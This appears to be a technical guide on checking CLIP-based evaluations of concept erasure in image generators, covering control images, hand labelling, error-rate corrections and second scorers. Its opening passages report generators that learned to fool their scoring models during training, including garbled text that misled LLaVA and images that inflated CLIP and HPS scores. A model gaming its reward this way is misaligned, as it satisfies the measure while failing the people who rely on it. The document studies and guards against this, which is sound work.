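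Image generators have learned to mislead scoring models when trained to raise their scores. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with rewards that included feedback from LLaVA. In one case, the generator learned a typographic attack that nobody had designed. It misled LLaVA by writing garbled text in the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas", which looks like an attempt at "six turtles".

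*GLIDE* (2021) compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance, which nudges the image at each step towards a higher similarity with the caption. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more. The researchers suspected that it was producing adversarial examples for the scoring model, so they asked people to compare the images. The results are Elo ratings, where a higher number means that people preferred those images more often.

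| Guidance | Match with the caption | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |

CLIP guidance got the higher CLIP score, but people preferred classifier-free guidance on both questions, so the score ranked the two methods wrongly. Images made with CLIP guidance still matched the captions much better than images made without guidance, so part of the higher score reflected a real improvement. The ratings are consistent with the suspicion about adversarial examples but don't prove it, since images can also score too high for other reasons.

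Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied HPS, a CLIP model fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer. As they trained the generator Janus-Pro to raise its HPS score, the colours became unnaturally strong and the images matched their prompts less accurately by other measures. Many images also contained distorted or duplicated objects. Given 202 pairs of images, one with such a defect and one without, HPS scored the one without the defect higher in 108 pairs, close to what guessing would achieve. Adding an object detector to the reward helped only partly.

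In all these cases, training raised a score, whereas erasure would lower one. Lowering a CLIP score is easier because an unrelated or ruined picture is enough, and people would see that the target was gone. Changes that people don't notice become more likely if training also penalises the generator for departing from the original picture of the target. The generator then has to lower the score while changing the picture as little as possible, as an attacker does.

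A brief search found no documented case of this in concept erasure, so it remains only a possibility. Training creates this risk only when it uses a CLIP similarity. ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation train or edit the model to match noise estimates or internal vectors, so their objectives don't reward images that mislead CLIP. With these methods, such images could be favoured only if researchers try many settings and keep the one with the lowest CLIP score. That is a much weaker way to find adversarial images than training against CLIP, but it would still favour settings whose images CLIP wrongly scores low.

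## How can a CLIP-based result be checked and corrected?

A researcher can catch many of these errors with a few control images, some hand labels and a second scorer. Suppose the researcher has erased Grumpy Cat from a generator, with "cat" as the anchor, and wants to know how many of the erased model's images still show Grumpy Cat. Numbers below without a named source are invented for illustration.

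### Fixing the scorer and testing it on photographs

The researcher first picks one CLIP model and keeps its weights fixed, because the score could also fall if the erasure changed the scorer. The write-up should give the exact version ("OpenAI ViT-L/14", not just "CLIP"), the source of the weights, the label texts and the scale of the scores.

The next step is to score perhaps 50 real photographs of Grumpy Cat twice, once before the erasure and once after, using the same code that will score the generated images. Erasing a concept from the generator can't change a photograph, so the two sets of scores must agree apart from tiny rounding differences. If they don't, the evaluation has loaded edited weights or changed something else, such as a label or the way it resizes images.

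The photographs can also be used to test whether CLIP recognises the target. If photographs of Grumpy Cat have an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with the name "Grumpy Cat" and photographs of other cats average 0.23, CLIP can distinguish them at least roughly. If both sets average 0.25, a low score is very little evidence of erasure, and the researcher needs a different scorer. Passing this test doesn't prove that CLIP will work on an erased model's images, because clear photographs are easier to recognise.

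### Finding the floor and the starting point

To interpret a low score, the researcher also needs scores for images known to lack the target. Pictures of ordinary cats matter most, because the erased model should now draw those. The original model can generate them from the prompt "a photo of a cat", and someone should check them for Grumpy Cat. A set of unrelated pictures shows how far the score drops when there is no cat.

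Suppose the pictures of ordinary cats average 0.23 and the unrelated pictures average 0.12. If the erased model's images average 0.22, that is about what they would score if they all showed ordinary cats. An average of 0.13 would be a worse result, even though it is lower, because it suggests that the model no longer draws cats for this prompt.

Evaluators should also run every test prompt on the original model. Li and colleagues chose prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reliably drew the target, then also tested Stable Diffusion 3. Before erasure, their detectors found no target in 31.4 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3's images. After erasure with UCE, the figure was 35.1 per cent, so almost all of UCE's apparent success predated the edit.

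Prompting with descriptions instead of names can cause an even larger error. Wei and colleagues prompted unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with short descriptions of celebrities that left out their names, and a face recogniser failed to find the right person in 96.0 per cent of images. MACE's 97.9 per cent on the same test is therefore very weak evidence of erasure.

### Varying the labels and reporting the distribution

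Because a count depends on the competing label, the researcher can repeat the classification with "cat", "Persian cat", "dog" and a longer name for the target, such as "Grumpy Cat, the internet celebrity cat", and report the count for each. The researcher should ideally choose these labels before looking at the erased model's scores, to avoid keeping only the label that gives the best result. If the share of images assigned to the target ranges from 2 to 40 per cent across these labels, reporting only the 2 per cent figure would be misleading.

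Researchers should report the average score with a histogram, drawn next to the histograms for the real Grumpy Cat photographs and the ordinary cats. If 190 images score about 0.22 and 10 score about 0.30, the average is only 0.224, but the histogram shows a small second group near the scores of the real photographs. Looking at the 20 highest-scoring images is a quick way to find any that still show Grumpy Cat. It won't find Grumpy Cat images with low CLIP scores, so researchers also need to label images by hand.

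### Labelling a sample by hand

The labellers should see a random sample of the erased model's images mixed with images from the original model, without knowing which model produced an image or how CLIP scored it. At least two people should label each image, with a rule for settling disagreements and a category for partial likenesses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that grade other models' answers, which is statistically the same problem. Its method treats the human labels as the truth, so unsettled disagreements would carry over into the corrected result.

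A random sample may contain few images that still show the erased concept. If 3 per cent of images still show Grumpy Cat, a sample of 200 will contain about six of them, which is too few to measure how often CLIP misses the cat. The researcher can instead sample separately from the images that CLIP classified as Grumpy Cat and from the rest, but must then weight each group's results by its size when combining them.

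For example, CLIP might flag 200 of 2,000 images as showing Grumpy Cat. The researcher labels 100 flagged images and 100 others, and finds Grumpy Cat in 70 of the first group and 5 of the second. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated 140 flagged and 90 unflagged images of Grumpy Cat. That is 11.5 per cent of all images, and CLIP flagged 61 per cent of them. Without the weighting, CLIP would seem to have flagged 70 out of 75, or 93 per cent.

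### Correcting the reported share

Two error rates connect CLIP's count with the truth. Sensitivity is the share of images with the target that the scorer flags, so low sensitivity means many missed detections. Specificity is the share of images without the target that it correctly leaves unflagged, so low specificity means many false alarms. If $p$ is the true share of images with the target and $q$ is the share that the scorer reports, then

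$$q=\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)$$

The first term counts correct detections and the second counts false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models used as graders.

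Suppose CLIP flags 10 per cent of the erased model's images and has a specificity of 0.97. The table shows how that 10 per cent would arise in a batch of 1,000 images.

| Sensitivity | Images with the target | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 28 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 189 | 76 | 113 | 24 | 19% |

The same reported 10 per cent is slightly too high in the first case and only about half the true share in the second. Lee and colleagues give the point at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

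$$p^*=\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity}}$$

On average, the scorer overcounts targets below this share and undercounts them above it. The share is 23 per cent at a sensitivity of 0.9 and about 5 per cent at 0.4.

When the target is very rare, most detections are false alarms, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. If 1 per cent of images show Grumpy Cat and specificity is 0.97, CLIP will flag about 3.9 per cent of images at a sensitivity of 0.9 and 3.5 per cent at 0.5. False alarms account for about 3 percentage points in both cases, so the researcher needs many labelled images without the target to measure specificity well.

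The formula can also give a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two reviewers had made similar comments. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so false alarms alone should produce a reported share of about 3.2 per cent. If the reported share is lower than that, the corrected share is negative, and the study sets it to zero. The true share may still be above zero, because this result shows only that the reports are no more frequent than the expected false alarms.

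The same study estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers, because comments on one paper are related. A test of erasure can similarly resample whole prompts, since ten images from one prompt provide less information than ten images from different prompts.

### Why the error rates must come from the erased model

The correction works only if the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled images and the images under test, though the share of images with the target may differ. In the EMMA test, CLIP agreed with people far less on erased models' images than on the original model's, which suggests that this condition can fail badly. The test's agreement scores can't be used in the formula because they compare whole lists of objects.

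On images from unedited Stable Diffusion, the CLIP classifier that Wang and colleagues checked had a sensitivity of 0.970 and a false-alarm rate of 0.55 per cent. Correcting for these rates changes a reported share of 10 per cent only slightly, to 9.8 per cent. If sensitivity on the erased model's images were 0.4 and the false-alarm rate were the same, the true share would be 24 per cent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly borrowed error rates can distort an estimate. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, by having two other models grade their responses to biology questions with known answers. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's responses than Qwen 2.5's.

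| Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a less accurate estimate of the difference between them than making no correction, and the 95 per cent intervals around both estimates excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model gave more accurate estimates, but their intervals were too wide to be useful.

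These were text answers rather than images, but the same thing could happen when comparing erasure methods. For "cat", UCE draws other animals and ESD may draw something unrelated, so CLIP could easily raise more false alarms on UCE's images than on ESD's. A researcher comparing the two methods therefore needs hand labels for images from both erased models.

Fiedler recommends publishing the sensitivity, the specificity and Youden's J (their sum minus one), each with a confidence interval. J is the denominator of the correction formula. An error of 1 percentage point in the reported share shifts the corrected share by about 1.1 points when J is 0.87 and by 2.7 points when J is 0.37.

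### When hand labels alone are better

The share of images showing the target in a hand-labelled random sample is already an estimate of the true share. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the automatic judgements gives a more precise estimate than this one. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. Even when both are 0.95, their formula favours the correction only if the true share is between about 6 and 94 per cent, and a fairly successful erasure could easily bring the share below 6 per cent. They tested seven language models on one benchmark of human preferences, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve on hand labels alone.

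The researcher can also combine the two. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the hand-labelled share $h$ and adjusts it:

$$\hat p=h+\lambda\,(q_{\text{all}}-q_{\text{hand}})$$

Here $q_{\text{hand}}$ is the share of hand-labelled images that CLIP flags, and $q_{\text{all}}$ is the share it flags in a much larger set from the same erased model. If CLIP flags 8 per cent of the labelled sample but 10 per cent of the larger set, the sample probably contained slightly too few targets, so the method raises the estimate. The factor $\lambda$ depends on how well CLIP agrees with the labels. If CLIP's flags are unrelated to the labels, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the estimate relies on the hand count alone.

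The next table continues the example in which CLIP flags 10 per cent of images. It gives approximate 95 per cent margins of error when people label 200 random images by hand and CLIP alone scores an unlimited number of others.

| Estimate | Sensitivity 0.9, true share 8% | Sensitivity 0.4, true share 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±3.8 points | ±5.4 points |
| Correction formula | ±2.9 points | ±9.8 points |
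| PPI++ | ±2.3 points | ±4.8 points |

When sensitivity is 0.4, the correction formula is much less precise than counting the hand labels, no matter how many extra images CLIP scores. PPI++ does best in both columns, though it improves only slightly on hand labels when CLIP is poor. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ found the right winner but overstated the lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points, so it isn't a complete remedy either.

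### No detections in 200 images

If CLIP flags none of 200 images, the researcher can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its detection rate is below about 1.5 per cent. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, the chance of no detections would be $0.985^{200}$, or about 5 per cent.

The true share of images with Grumpy Cat could be higher, because CLIP misses some of them. Dividing the bound by the sensitivity gives an upper limit for the true share:

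| Sensitivity | No detections in 200 images | No detections in 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 1.5% |

The researcher doesn't need the specificity for this calculation, because false alarms could only have added detections. The sensitivity is needed, and it is harder to get. If CLIP flagged 10 of 20 surviving targets in the hand-labelled set, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 0.27, which would raise the limit for 200 images from 3.0 to about 5.5 per cent. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, there is no useful limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automatic judges of customer transactions, draws the same conclusion about a near-zero rate from a judge that misses most defects.

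These limits also assume independent images and apply only to the prompts that the researcher tested.

### Choosing a second scorer

A second scorer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from CLIP. Another CLIP version is the easiest to add because it needs no new labels. It can expose a fault in one set of weights, but its training is similar, so it may make many of the same mistakes. Many OpenCLIP models, for example, were trained on LAION images that had been filtered using CLIP.

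SigLIP differs more from CLIP in its data and training loss. It can also estimate the probability that a single image and text match, without competing labels, although the researcher still has to choose a threshold. But like CLIP, it learned from web captions, and some adversarial patterns mislead both models. None of the erasure studies discussed so far compares SigLIP's scores with human labels on images from erased models, so its accuracy on those images is unknown.

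Classifiers trained on fixed categories can be more independent of CLIP. An ImageNet ResNet-50, for example, is trained on labels rather than captions and uses no part of CLIP. But it has no category for Grumpy Cat, and other classifiers of this kind have also done worse on erased models' images. Some classifiers depend on CLIP in a less obvious way. For unsafe images, Wei and colleagues combine NudeNet and ML-Decoder with Q16, a classifier that uses CLIP's image vectors and so could miss whatever those vectors leave out.

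Vision-language models can answer a direct question about almost any target, and recent erasure papers increasingly use them. *CRCE* (2025) has one describe each image and answer yes or no to whether it shows the named target. *Mosaic* (2026) gives Qwen3-VL-8B three reference pictures of the target as well as the generated image and its prompt. The reference pictures should help when the model can't recognize a character from its name alone. Including the prompt is riskier, because the words "Grumpy Cat" might make the model more likely to identify an ordinary cat as Grumpy Cat.

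*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that GPT-5's ratings of images from erased models follow a trend consistent with human ratings. This supports using such a model as a judge to compare methods, but doesn't establish its sensitivity or specificity. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, reported too many violations in the earlier comparison with human labels.

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, but some other vision-language models don't. Google's PaliGemma uses SigLIP's encoder, and Qwen3-VL's encoder started from SigLIP 2. Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained a new encoder, but they began with CLIP-style training on images and captions. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which encoder GPT-4o uses.

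| Second scorer | What it adds | What it may share with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Another CLIP version | Different weights, often different data | Training method, web captions |
| SigLIP | Different loss and data, no need for competing labels | Web captions, one vector per image |
| ImageNet classifier | Training on fixed labels | Little, but it covers few targets |
| Classifier built on CLIP vectors | Training on labelled examples | CLIP's image encoder |
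| Vision-language model | Direct questions about almost any target | Sometimes the image encoder itself |

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, considered independence when designing their evaluation method, EraseEval. They tested erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and avoided scorers that use its text encoder, although one of their image-quality measures still uses an OpenAI CLIP image encoder. They have GPT-4o describe the image and PaliGemma check it, and they count the erasure as a failure only if both find the target. They found that GPT-4o didn't always provide a description, possibly because of its safety training. An evaluation should report these cases separately, since counting them as "target absent" would make the erasure look better.

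Requiring two scorers to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. If each has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97 and their errors are independent, the combination has a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.999. Counting the target as present when either scorer finds it raises sensitivity to 0.99 but lowers specificity to 0.94. This second rule is safer when the main concern is missing images that still show the target, as long as people check the flagged images.

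The hand-labelled images show how independent the two scorers' errors are. Suppose 100 of the images contain Grumpy Cat, and CLIP and a second scorer each miss 50. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss about 25 of the same images. If both miss 45 of the same images, the second scorer has found only 5 cats that CLIP missed, even if its architecture and training data differ from CLIP's.
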